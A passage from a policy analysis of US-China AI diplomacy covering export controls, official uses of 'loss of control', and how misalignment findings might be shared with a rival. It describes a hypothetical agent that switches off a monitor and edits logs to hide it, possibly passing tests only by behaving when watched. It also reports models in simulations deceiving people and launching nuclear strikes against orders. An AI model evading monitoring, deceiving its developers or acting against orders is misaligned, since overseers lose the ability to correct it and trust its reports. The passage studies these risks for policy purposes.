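Tighter enforcement did not stop the talks either. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, to protest the trials of dissidents. He and Brezhnev signed SALT II within a year. In 1987 Americans learned that a subsidiary of Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could help make quieter submarine propellers. This caused an uproar in Congress, but the two countries still signed the INF Treaty that December.

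CoCom is strong evidence that an embargo does not make arms control impossible. It is weaker evidence of how much an embargo hinders arms control, because the Soviet position differed from China's. The Soviet Union could build as many missiles as it wanted without Western parts, so it could negotiate over them as roughly an equal. American chips, by contrast, are an important input to the AI systems that an agreement might limit. CoCom also predated the arms talks, whereas the chip controls cut off products that Chinese companies were already buying.

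China can retaliate in ways that the Soviet Union could not. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). This leverage may help keep talks going, since Beijing has less need to cancel a meeting over a chip rule if it can restrict minerals in response.

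### Does pressure bring Beijing to the table?

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that the threat of further controls gives China a reason to stay close to Trump. "China needs to stop this spiral," she says in the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Her argument explains why Xi would want a friendly summit, but it does not show that he would want to discuss misalignment.

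Another version of the argument relies on the American lead in AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". A government that doubts it can win a race might prefer to agree on some rules. But it might also put off talks until it had caught up, and the leading country may see little need to negotiate. The chip controls were already strict at the time of the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation showed little interest in runaway AI.

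Others see chips as something to bargain with, and an episode from 2025 suggests that controls can be used this way. On 29 September, the Bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. In October, Beijing broadened its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, reports that the American suspension followed the trade negotiations with China.

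Each side had mostly traded away something it had only just introduced, and neither promised anything about AI safety in return. China had leverage too, since its mineral controls had helped push Washington to back down in the trade war that year.

It is also unclear how much China wants the chips on offer. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne. The 900,000 approvals suggest more demand, but the approved chips have not necessarily been delivered. If Bessent is right, offering to sell more H200s would gain the United States little in the talks. Chinese companies might still pay a great deal for Nvidia's best chips, which the administration does not want to sell.

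The argument for using export controls to protect the United States' lead also conflicts with the argument for using them in bargaining, because the United States cannot keep the control on a particular chip and also give it up in exchange for something.

### Controls, retaliation and talks, 2022 to 2026

| Date | US controls | Chinese countermeasures | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2022 | first chip rule, 7 October | no immediate trade measure | Beijing had cancelled military talks in August, over Taiwan |
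| October–November 2023 | tighter chip rule, 17 October | licences for graphite exports, 20 October | Woodside summit agreed on AI talks and renewed military contacts |
| April–May 2024 | clarifications to the 2023 rules, 4 April | none | Geneva talks on AI, in May |
| November–December 2024 | limits on chipmaking, 2 December | ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 16 November |
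| January–May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued, then shelved | rare earth controls in April, after new US tariffs | maritime talks in April; none on AI |
| September–November 2025 | restrictions on affiliates, then suspended | wider rare earth controls, then suspended along with the minerals ban | leaders and defence ministers met |
| December 2025–May 2026 | H200 sales allowed | ban stayed suspended | quiet discussions of an AI channel by May |
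| June–September 2026 | a step to close "loopholes", by early June | verbal protest | AI dialogue and incident channel agreed |
| November 2026 | rule on overseas data centres, 16 November | threat of countermeasures; minerals pause extended | maritime talks, 18–20 November; Shenzhen summit, 19 November |

New controls have not reliably stopped the two governments from talking. The Woodside summit came four weeks after the tighter rule of 2023, and the Shenzhen summit came three days after the rule on data centres. Beijing has mostly responded to trade restrictions with its own. It cited Taiwan when it cut off security talks in August 2022 and July 2024.

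Relaxing the controls did not bring quick results either. The AI dialogue came nine months after the approval of H200 sales, and in that time Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face gave both governments other reasons to talk. Controls were both tightened and loosened during the gap of more than two years after Geneva. The Trump administration's early lack of interest probably explains more of that gap than the chip controls do.

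### Beijing's response in November 2026

Chinese officials said the November rule breached what the two leaders had agreed. The Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that Washington had stretched the concept of national security and interfered in normal trade between China and other countries. The ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

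Two days later Xi told Trump that disagreements they could not settle at once "should be managed constructively". The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. On 24 November, Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

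Chinese scholars have given reasons why Beijing might be patient. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the US chip rule on domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Washington. If Xi's advisers agree, they have good reason to keep working with Trump and wait for the quarrel to pass. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the Shenzhen meeting was the friendliest of the year, but warned against "excessive illusions" because no summit would change America's decision to compete. Xi may also want calm relations before a party leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

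The events of November are the best evidence for the view that export controls and cooperation can coexist. But the Shenzhen commitment on military AI rests on Bessent's account, and a promise that vague is easy to make during a dispute. Bessent also said that the commitment had "nothing to do with competition".

The rule had also barely begun to affect Chinese companies. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, the minerals pause ends on 27 January, and the deadline for data centres falls in mid-February. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the pause lasts only two months and that China still bans sales of these minerals to US military users. If Beijing retaliates in February, perhaps by dropping the AI dialogue, the events of November will look much less encouraging.

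### Limits of the evidence

Dates alone are weak evidence of cause, partly because officials choose them. In September 2026, for example, the administration reportedly held back an announcement of new tariffs until after Xi's visit. A summit may therefore go ahead undisturbed because governments avoided announcing their most provocative measures around the same time. There are also few cases, and in most of them relations over trade or Taiwan were changing at the same time.

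The sequence also leaves out talks that never took place. China might have sent more technical experts to Geneva, or agreed to a second round, if it had been able to buy the chips it wanted. Even Remler and Sullivan disagree about why the Chinese delegation was so unresponsive.

Export controls appear to restrict what the two sides can usefully discuss, but they have not prevented dialogue altogether, as the meetings in Woodside, Lima and Shenzhen show. So far the governments have agreed to exchange views, warn each other of accidents and keep people in charge of certain military decisions. None of this requires China to accept a limit on its computing power from the United States, which already restricts its supply of chips.

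## Loss of control in official military and security documents

What officials mean by "control" partly determines whether the agreements between Washington and Beijing cover a frontier AI system that escapes human oversight.

Military officials who warn of losing control of AI mostly mean weapons and command systems. The clearest statements about losing control of frontier AI come from AI companies and scientists. A few civilian officials come close to describing this risk, as does one passage in the 2026 REAIM document, which neither the United States nor China endorsed.

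Which sense a speaker means is usually clear from what they think will get out of control and who is supposed to prevent it. A speaker who worries about a drone and wants a better-trained operator means the military sense, while one who worries about an advanced model and wants it tested before release more likely means the frontier sense. Politicians also use the phrase more loosely, to mean that a technology is developing faster than governments can regulate it.

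These are the main statements of 2026:

| Date | Speaker or text | Words used | What might get out of control | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | REAIM Pathways to Action | "loss of control" | military AI | a better shared understanding of the risks |
| 11 March | Jiang Bin, Chinese defence ministry | "technological runaway" | military AI | human control of weapons |
| June | Li Qiang, Chinese premier | "losing control of technology" | technology in general | regulation that keeps pace |
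| 15 September | commentary in the PLA's newspaper | autonomous systems out of control | military systems | international rules, mainly through the UN |
| 16 September | Dong Jun, Chinese defence minister | governance out of control | the conduct of governments | security talks on AI |
| 23 September | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | losing control of advanced models | frontier AI | common standards and incident reports |
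| 24 September | Xi Jinping | AI should stay under human control | AI in general | better communication with Washington |
| 10 November | Scott Bessent, US Treasury Secretary | "human judgment firmly in command" | advanced models | an exchange of best practices |

None of these statements creates a legal duty.

The promises of human control in the Lima statement and UN resolution 80/23 cover nuclear decisions, and the one in China's 2025 white paper covers weapons systems. A government could therefore keep all three promises while a company in its territory lost control of a civilian model.

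### The REAIM document of 2026

The phrase "loss of control" appears once in the document published by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in the opening paragraph. There the endorsing governments recognise the need to better understand the risks of military AI, "including miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation". The rest of the list suggests the military sense, since miscalculation and escalation happen between armed forces in a crisis.

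The remedies fit that reading, because operator training, record-keeping and a clear chain of command would help much more with a stray patrol drone than with a civilian model that had escaped its test environment.

The document also asks governments to consider the risks of "unanticipated, emergent behaviours", which nobody designed and which may appear only when a system is in real-world use. A frontier model can produce them, but so can a swarm of fairly simple drones whose individual rules combine badly. The governments want risk assessments of "AI-enabled military systems", so the passage is still about the armed forces' own equipment.

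A paragraph on assurance, the work of showing that a system is reliable and secure enough to use, comes closer to the frontier sense. The endorsers say that governments and others should anticipate "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods", and name artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence as examples. People who worry about frontier AI similarly fear that developers will build systems whose safety nobody knows how to establish.

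But the paragraph is about the limits of testing. It doesn't say that such a system might pursue its own aims or resist correction, and the document never mentions misalignment. It also doesn't say what a defence ministry should do if its assurance methods fall behind, so a ministry could satisfy it by commissioning a study and then deploy the system anyway.

The most useful measure for frontier AI is probably a later recommendation that governments, companies and universities work together on research, including interpretability. Better understanding how a model works internally would help whether it was running in a military headquarters or a company's data centre. The endorsers only "invite" others to do this, as with everything else in the document.

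### Chinese military spokesmen

Chinese defence officials have used stronger language than the REAIM governments, usually while criticising the United States. In *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, Jiang Bin (2026), a senior colonel and defence ministry spokesman, was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and that US forces had used AI heavily in operations against Venezuela and Iran. He said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies risked "technological runaway", and that the future shown in the film *The Terminator* could one day come true.

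In that film a military computer system turns on the people who built it. The system commands weapons and has aims its makers did not intend, so the story combines both senses of loss of control. Jiang may therefore have come closer to the frontier worry than any other Chinese officer in these texts. But he attributed the danger to the United States letting AI influence decisions in war too much, and he didn't mention how developers train or test their models. He proposed that people remain in charge of military AI and that the United Nations have the central role in making rules.

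The Chinese and English versions of his answer also differ. The English says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", while the Chinese says only that people should have the leading role in military uses of AI. The English wording matches the white paper, so it probably reflects existing policy, but negotiators trying to define human control would have to ask which version China meant.

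An article by Xie Siqiang (2026) in the *PLA Daily* more straightforwardly treats loss of control in the military sense. Xie, who works at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, was writing on the eve of the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing. He warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that autonomous systems running out of control could escalate a conflict. His warnings are close to the REAIM list.

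Xie said participants at earlier forums had agreed that military AI must stay under human control and follow international rules. He said one of them, a UNESCO expert, had warned that the militarisation of AI could become a global threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Even that warning was about what armed forces might do with AI. Xie wanted countries at every stage of development to help write the rules, mainly through the UN.

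### Dong Jun at the Xiangshan Forum

Dong Jun, China's defence minister, opened the forum on 16 September 2026. About 2,000 people attended, including official delegations from nearly 100 countries, regions and international organisations. His speech, which is easy to misread, is the most senior recent statement on AI by a Chinese defence official.

Sputnik's *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026) gives a long account in Chinese of Dong's speech, in which he uses *shikong*, the ordinary Chinese word for being out of control. Jiang's and Xie's warnings use the same word, but Dong applies it to governance, in a passage criticising other governments that try to cure their domestic troubles by causing trouble abroad and that use threats of force to get their way. Someone who searched the speech for the word might wrongly conclude that China's defence minister had warned of runaway AI.

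He later turned to AI and named two worries about new fields of technology: military misuse and risks that spread across boundaries. He said states should prepare early by discussing how to hold security talks on AI, outer space and the deep sea. Business Standard quotes him in English as urging governments to "strengthen risk assessment, experience sharing, and the establishment of rules and governance".

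Dong's worry about spreading risks is weak evidence that he had in mind an AI system escaping one country and doing damage in another, though it could in principle include that. He was describing AI, space and the deep sea in the same sentence, and debris from a destroyed satellite also crosses boundaries. ABC Color's *El ministro chino de Defensa pide "prepararse antes de que llueva"* (2026) interprets his concern as being about militarisation and inadequate regulation, which seems the safer reading.

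Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave AI even less prominence. Its summary says Dong wanted better security governance in "emerging fields" but doesn't name AI.

Still, China's defence minister used the speech to call for security talks on AI. Gregory Allen had complained in 2022 that the PLA would not discuss the subject. Dong addressed the offer to all countries and didn't mention the United States directly. Neither government reported any discussion of AI at the crisis talks seven weeks later.

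Press reports disagree about who led the American defence delegation at the forum. Business Standard says Washington sent Cynthia Carras, who later led the American side at the crisis talks. CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) reports that she withdrew and a brigadier general led the delegation instead. Either way, the Pentagon had people in Beijing who could have asked what Dong meant.

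### What China's civilian leaders say

China's premier has spoken about loss of control more directly than its defence minister has. Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026 that there were "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He warned of serious consequences if regulation failed to keep pace.

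Li probably did not mean loss of control in the military sense, since he was speaking mostly to business and technology leaders and not about weapons. But he also mentioned ethical lapses and proposed faster regulation as the remedy, so he may have meant only that governments were falling behind. Officials worried about AI agents escaping their developers, or about fraud and job losses, could have used the same words.

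Xi's remarks in Washington that September are also open to interpretation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and make it serve public welfare. The reference to public welfare suggests he was thinking of more than the battlefield. But American negotiators can't tell from it whether he would regard an agent that evades its developer's monitoring as a failure of human control or only as a computer crime.

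### The Security Council debates

The UN Security Council's first meeting on AI risks, in 2023, covered more than AI's use as a weapon. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Like Li's phrase, "runaway horse" could describe poor regulation as easily as a system that resists its developers. The Council met on AI again in 2024, with US Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair.

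The frontier sense of loss of control was much clearer on 23 September 2026, when France convened another meeting and invited the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He was worried about AI making decisions that people could no longer understand or control. Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly.

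Amodei also asked states to agree on a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and dealing with loss of control, and ways to verify what a model can do. He also wanted governments to report serious safety incidents to each other. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing were already discussing would provide some of this reporting between the two countries.

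Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for governments to license frontier AI. Licensing would impose a much stronger duty than anything in the REAIM document, because developers would need the state's permission.

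Governments responded in very different ways. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that the companies were right and that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global standards for developing it safely.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". He also rejected new global institutions, telling the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said international bodies should instead share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise.

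Kratsios rejected a remedy, but his words are compatible with believing the danger is real. He preferred sharing best practices, which is close to what Bessent later proposed to China. The American position at the UN therefore doesn't rule out discussing loss of control with Beijing, as long as nobody expects the discussion to slow American companies down.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Emergency response would be useful whether an AI agent attacked foreign networks itself or a terrorist used AI to attack them, and press accounts of his speech don't say which he meant.

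The Council also heard about a real incident when Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described the attack on his company by OpenAI's agents. The attack is a fairly good example of frontier loss of control, although people did eventually stop the agents. Delangue drew a different lesson, that AI is also useful for defence. His company had relied on a Chinese model to fight off the attack because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

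Those restrictions are partly safety measures, since a model that refuses to help with hacking is harder to misuse. A security official could conclude from Delangue's story that the best protection against runaway agents is a capable model without such limits. Loss of control would then be a reason to build up one's own AI as well as to cooperate.

Few of the people who raised the danger from frontier AI at the Council came from a security establishment. Altman, Amodei and Delangue run companies, Bengio is a scientist, and Miliband is a foreign minister. No serving officer is mentioned among the speakers in the press accounts. The day before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had warned of "killer robots", a more familiar concern in military talks.

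### The American account of the talks with China

Bessent's speech of 10 November comes closer to the frontier sense of loss of control than anything else in either government's public account of the bilateral talks. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times. "Release" is a term for commercial models, though armed forces also test weapons before using them. Bessent was also talking about the technology as a whole, and he had earlier mentioned planning for uncontrollable AI agents.

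The agreement on human involvement that he reported from Shenzhen ten days later covered only military decisions, so it doesn't show that the leaders had endorsed the rest of his agenda.

An exchange of practices also obliges each side to do little. American officials could describe how they check whether a model hides its behaviour from testers, and their Chinese counterparts could listen and do nothing. Even so, the exchange would present the frontier sense of "loss of control" to Chinese officials in a form they could respond to without first agreeing that AI might threaten humanity.

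### What may be missing from public texts

Officials tailor their public statements to their audience. Jiang was replying to a question that invited him to criticise Washington, and Dong was speaking to delegations from many developing countries, for whom runaway frontier models may not be a pressing concern. Either man's ministry could be studying misalignment without saying so. Governments also leave subjects out of joint documents when they can't agree on the wording, so a subject's absence from a published text is weak evidence that nobody raised it. For example, people who attended the 2024 Geneva meeting later told reporters that runaway AI had come up there.

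Experts outside government have gone further. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to the Chinese edition of a CISS report. In the English edition, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a Tsinghua participant writes that American and Chinese experts discuss "loss-of-control risks".

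The two institutions have also each published three studies of AI terminology, which help prepare officials who may use the same word for different dangers. The CISS report covers AI safety, artificial general intelligence and military AI in separate essays, so it can discuss frontier systems without treating them as a kind of weapon.

These talks show that Chinese specialists in international security understand the frontier sense of "loss of control" and will discuss it with Americans, but they don't show the same of the PLA. The participants speak for themselves, and nothing they agree binds a ministry. Some of what they say may reach officials privately, as advocates of Track 2 hope, but so far Chinese officers' public statements about AI show little sign of it.

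## Whether security officials can carry misalignment concerns to a rival

Suppose researchers at an American AI company are testing an unreleased coding agent. They find that it switched off a monitoring tool and altered the log to hide this, without being told to. They retrain it and the behaviour stops, but they can't tell whether they fixed the problem or only taught the agent to behave during tests. Chinese developers use similar methods and may run into the same problem, so the researchers want Beijing to know.

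For a finding about misalignment to reach China through a security channel, an American agency has to take it seriously, explain it in terms other officials understand and get permission to disclose it. Chinese officials then have to believe it, and the two governments have to agree on a response.

### From the laboratory to the other government

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over systems a thousand times more capable than people, VOA reports. That warning is too general for a security agency to do much with. The agency could do more with a test result, but it might value the result as evidence of a useful capability rather than of misalignment. Mythos alarmed Washington because it could break into networks, and an intelligence service may see an agent that can defeat a monitoring tool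 as a promising way to do the same.

Officers can more easily recognise misalignment as their own problem when experiments use military settings. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 language models in simulations. Some deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not make the models safer. Any officer who has worked with nuclear weapons would understand a launch against orders, but an official could reply that these were simulations and that nobody intends to give a language model control of nuclear weapons.

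Before the September 2026 summit, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, described loss of control through misalignment as a national security risk that could lead to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governments already have officials responsible for protecting infrastructure, so a warning in those terms can be addressed to them.

**Translation.** Security officials already have words for machines and people that do what they shouldn't. Each would get part of the finding across:

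| Official's term | What it gets right | What it leaves out | What officials would tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | nobody ordered the agent to do it | the cause may lie in how the company trained the agent, so it could recur in other models | find the fault and repair it |
| Unauthorised action | the agent went beyond what people had allowed | no disloyal person is behind it | tighten permissions and add locks |
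| Cyberattack | the agent defeated a security measure | no government or criminal chose the target | identify the attacker and respond |

"Accident" is probably the best of these terms for a first conversation, because it doesn't imply that anyone is to blame. But it suggests a broken part that can be found and replaced, like a cracked valve, and the company in the example doesn't know what to replace. None of the three terms conveys that good behaviour during a test may prove very little, which is what would be most useful for a Chinese developer to know.

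*Topics for track IIs*, a paper from the research group IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), points out that governments may have security reasons to keep quiet about what their AI can do. The details that would help a Chinese developer look for misalignment would also show how to get past American monitoring. The officials who clear a warning for release might therefore cut it until it was nearly useless.

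The finding might not qualify for the new incident channel. Bessent proposed the alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A test in which an agent misbehaved but harmed nobody probably wouldn't meet that threshold, although a warning would help most at that stage.

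Disclosure could also provoke the other side. Fujimoto and Benz mention a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage a rival's project if it looks like a bid to dominate AI. An official who admits that a very capable model is hard to control reveals that the model exists and gives the rival a reason to attack.

Jake Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see proposals to limit a capability as "a trap", and the same suspicion applies to warnings about misalignment. A warning that a training method is unsafe implies that someone should use it less, and the country that is behind has more to lose by slowing down. Kimmel notes that a recent article in Chinese state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

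Even agreement might be misleading. In July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that these words can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. A Chinese official could sincerely agree that AI agents must be controllable, but mean that China should not depend on American ones.

Americans would be suspicious of a Chinese warning as well. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that people in Washington can't believe China isn't pursuing artificial general intelligence. They wonder whether its talk of practical applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains". If a Chinese general brought the Pentagon a finding about a deceptive AI agent, some of his listeners would assume he wanted to slow down American AI labs.

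The easiest commitment to agree on is more talks. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest regular updates, perhaps with a promise to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. Anything that changed how companies train models would need approval from top leaders. An American officer could not have promised more than Trump, who wrote before the September summit that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

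Governments may also find other AI risks easier to agree on. When Kimmel asked former negotiators and Track 2 participants to rate possible topics, these came out best on feasibility and value combined:

- the risk that AI models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

The first three are mainly about people misusing AI that works as they intend. They appeal to negotiators because the United States and China both fear terrorists and criminals, and neither has to admit that its own systems are unreliable. A message about an agent hiding its actions could therefore lead to an agreement about terrorists. That agreement might be well worth having, but it wouldn't help a developer who can't tell whether retraining has worked.

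### Why officials might succeed

Misalignment resembles problems that armies already expect, such as subordinates misreading orders, equipment doing something nobody planned, and people acting without permission. An officer can discuss an AI agent that exceeded its instructions without first deciding whether machines have goals or whether artificial general intelligence is close. This helps when talking to officials who, in Sullivan's account, found misalignment "a bit abstract".

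A retired official may also be able to reach a defence minister when a serving one can't. In July 2023, weeks after China had declined a formal meeting between its defence minister, Li Shangfu, and his US counterpart, Li received Henry Kissinger in Beijing, though Kissinger held no office (The Washington Times, 2023). Few others could have done the same, because Beijing's regard for Kissinger went back to the 1970s.

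Military support can protect a policy at home, and Kennedy and Nixon courted the Joint Chiefs for that reason. A president who wants to tell Beijing about an American failure will look less weak if generals say the warning makes Americans safer. The generals themselves get less protection than the president. Royal Allison, for example, lost his place on the SALT delegation after defending an agreement that his superiors had endorsed.

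The alternatives to security officials have problems too. At the UN, Amodei clearly described the danger of losing control of AI, but he also wrote that September that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". A Chinese official wary of a trap has at least as much reason to suspect Amodei as to suspect an American general. Independent scientists give less reason for suspicion, but they can't easily get the PLA's attention.

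### Why they might fail

Officers are reluctant to tell a rival that their own systems are unreliable. If the PLA learned that an American command system sometimes ignored its operators, it might look for ways to trigger the fault, or doubt that the United States could carry out its threats as planned. Moscow had similar reasons to keep quiet about the false alarm Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983. An American general would probably find a company's failure easier to discuss than the Pentagon's, but he would know less about it.

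Some of the people best qualified to explain misalignment would be especially unwelcome in Beijing. On 8 September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, according to The Straits Times. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Bessent proposed the alert system 12 days later. If NSA specialists had come along to explain how AI agents evade monitoring, the Chinese side would have been hearing from one of the agencies that had just made these accusations.

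Expertise is scarce even without these quarrels. Kimmel writes that both governments are at an early stage of recruiting people who can work with frontier laboratories on policy. An officer who has memorised a briefing may be unable to answer follow-up questions. If a Chinese engineer asked whether the agent's behaviour came from its training data or from the way the company rewarded it, the American officer might have to send the question home and wait weeks for permission to answer.

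There is also no agreed way to prove that a model is misaligned. An inspector under the INF Treaty could show a sceptic a neutron reading, but according to Fujimoto and Benz, methods for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. The Americans might have only their own logs, from a model they would never let China examine.

American officials could get around this by sending a test instead of a conclusion. Chinese developers could run the test on their own agents without having to trust the Americans, and would lose little time if the agents passed. This works only for tests that are safe to share, which probably include a check for whether an agent tampers with a monitoring tool.

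During an incident, a denial of hostile intent might be slightly easier to believe if it came from an officer the other side knew. It would help much more if the two sides had already discussed misbehaving AI agents, so that blaming one didn't sound like an invented excuse.

Security officials therefore seem well suited to reporting an event but much less suited to explaining an unsettled research finding. They could say that an AI agent is acting without orders and describe how to block it. To persuade China that a common training method is unreliable, they would need scientists with them.

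### What an agreement would bind

Even a message that arrived intact might lead to an agreement between officials who can't carry it out. Cold War governments owned the missiles they limited, and the admirals who agreed not to harass each other's ships could give orders to their captains. The Pentagon has no such authority over the company in the example.

David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in unofficial talks with China, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that no state has a monopoly on AI and that "intergovernmental" in UN usage generally means companies are not invited. The organisations whose conduct would have to change might therefore be excluded from the negotiations.

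The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen has the same gap, since it covers military operations and not how a company trains its agents.

A reporting law would give a government information from AI companies but wouldn't change how they train models. Military contracts could require particular tests, which would give the Pentagon some influence, though mainly over the products it buys. A licensing law could cover unreleased models as well, but American negotiators can't promise one while the president opposes new regulation. Some in Congress want to go further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, VOA reports. An agreement that depended on her side winning that debate would not reassure Beijing.

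China already regulates its AI companies, but the PLA doesn't write the rules. A Chinese officer couldn't commit DeepSeek to a training standard, just as an American officer couldn't commit OpenAI to one.

The 2015 cyber agreement between Xi and Obama shows how a promise can fail when it depends on what a government knows. Each government said it would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise not to knowingly allow dangerous AI training would have the same weakness. A government could say it hadn't known what a company was doing, and the other might respond with an accusation like the one the United States made about the Chinese firms in September 2026.

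An agreement is possible even when the technology is privately owned. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and member states must pass laws that apply the treaty to their own companies. Governments could do something similar for large AI developers, but that would require legislation and the companies' cooperation, and security officials can't provide either.

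### Experts outside government

Unofficial talks can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, and sometimes include the missing scientists. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has counted 12 Track 2 (unofficial) dialogues on AI between China and Western countries, according to Kimmel.

These talks are easier partly because no one in them can make commitments. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop just before leaving for the Track 2 meeting in Thailand that the talks are meant to allow candid discussions that might not be possible between governments. Edelman adds that governments keep "total deniability", and that serving officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions.

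The exchange between Brookings and Tsinghua University is the closest of these talks to official security policy. Its participants found early on that they lacked common definitions, so they began writing a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich, the first terms they discussed included weapons systems, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They published the glossary in August 2024.

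Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that by comparing definitions "we could begin to map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Such comparisons are useful preparation for the translation problem. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, the organisers refer to "parallel glossaries", which suggests that the two sides did not always agree on a single meaning.

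The best case that the Track 2 talks influenced official policy concerns nuclear weapons. Participants agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and Brookings (2025) presents the Lima statement as Biden and Xi's endorsement of that principle. The agreement came before the statement, but the United States had already made a broader promise with Britain and France in 2022 and didn't need Track 2 experts to suggest it. The talks could have mattered more in Beijing, where they may have shown officials that Chinese specialists found the idea acceptable. Nobody has published evidence of that, and the talks' influence is hard to trace because they are deniable, which is also why participants can speak frankly.

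In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy and Schonander also credit the exchange with helping to prepare the official talks in Geneva in 2024. If so, the preparation was not enough. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings exchange, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and says the two governments arrived expecting to discuss different things. He wants officials to agree on an agenda before the next meeting. An unofficial group could help with that, but only if the official meeting's planners listen to it.

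Neither of these possible successes was about misalignment. The exchange has also produced a 2026 report on AI risks from non-state actors, again the easiest kind of risk to discuss with a rival.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety deal with misalignment much more directly. They bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One was copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. Another was deceiving its developers about its capabilities or its tendency to cross the other lines, which is very close to the case of the agent with the altered log.

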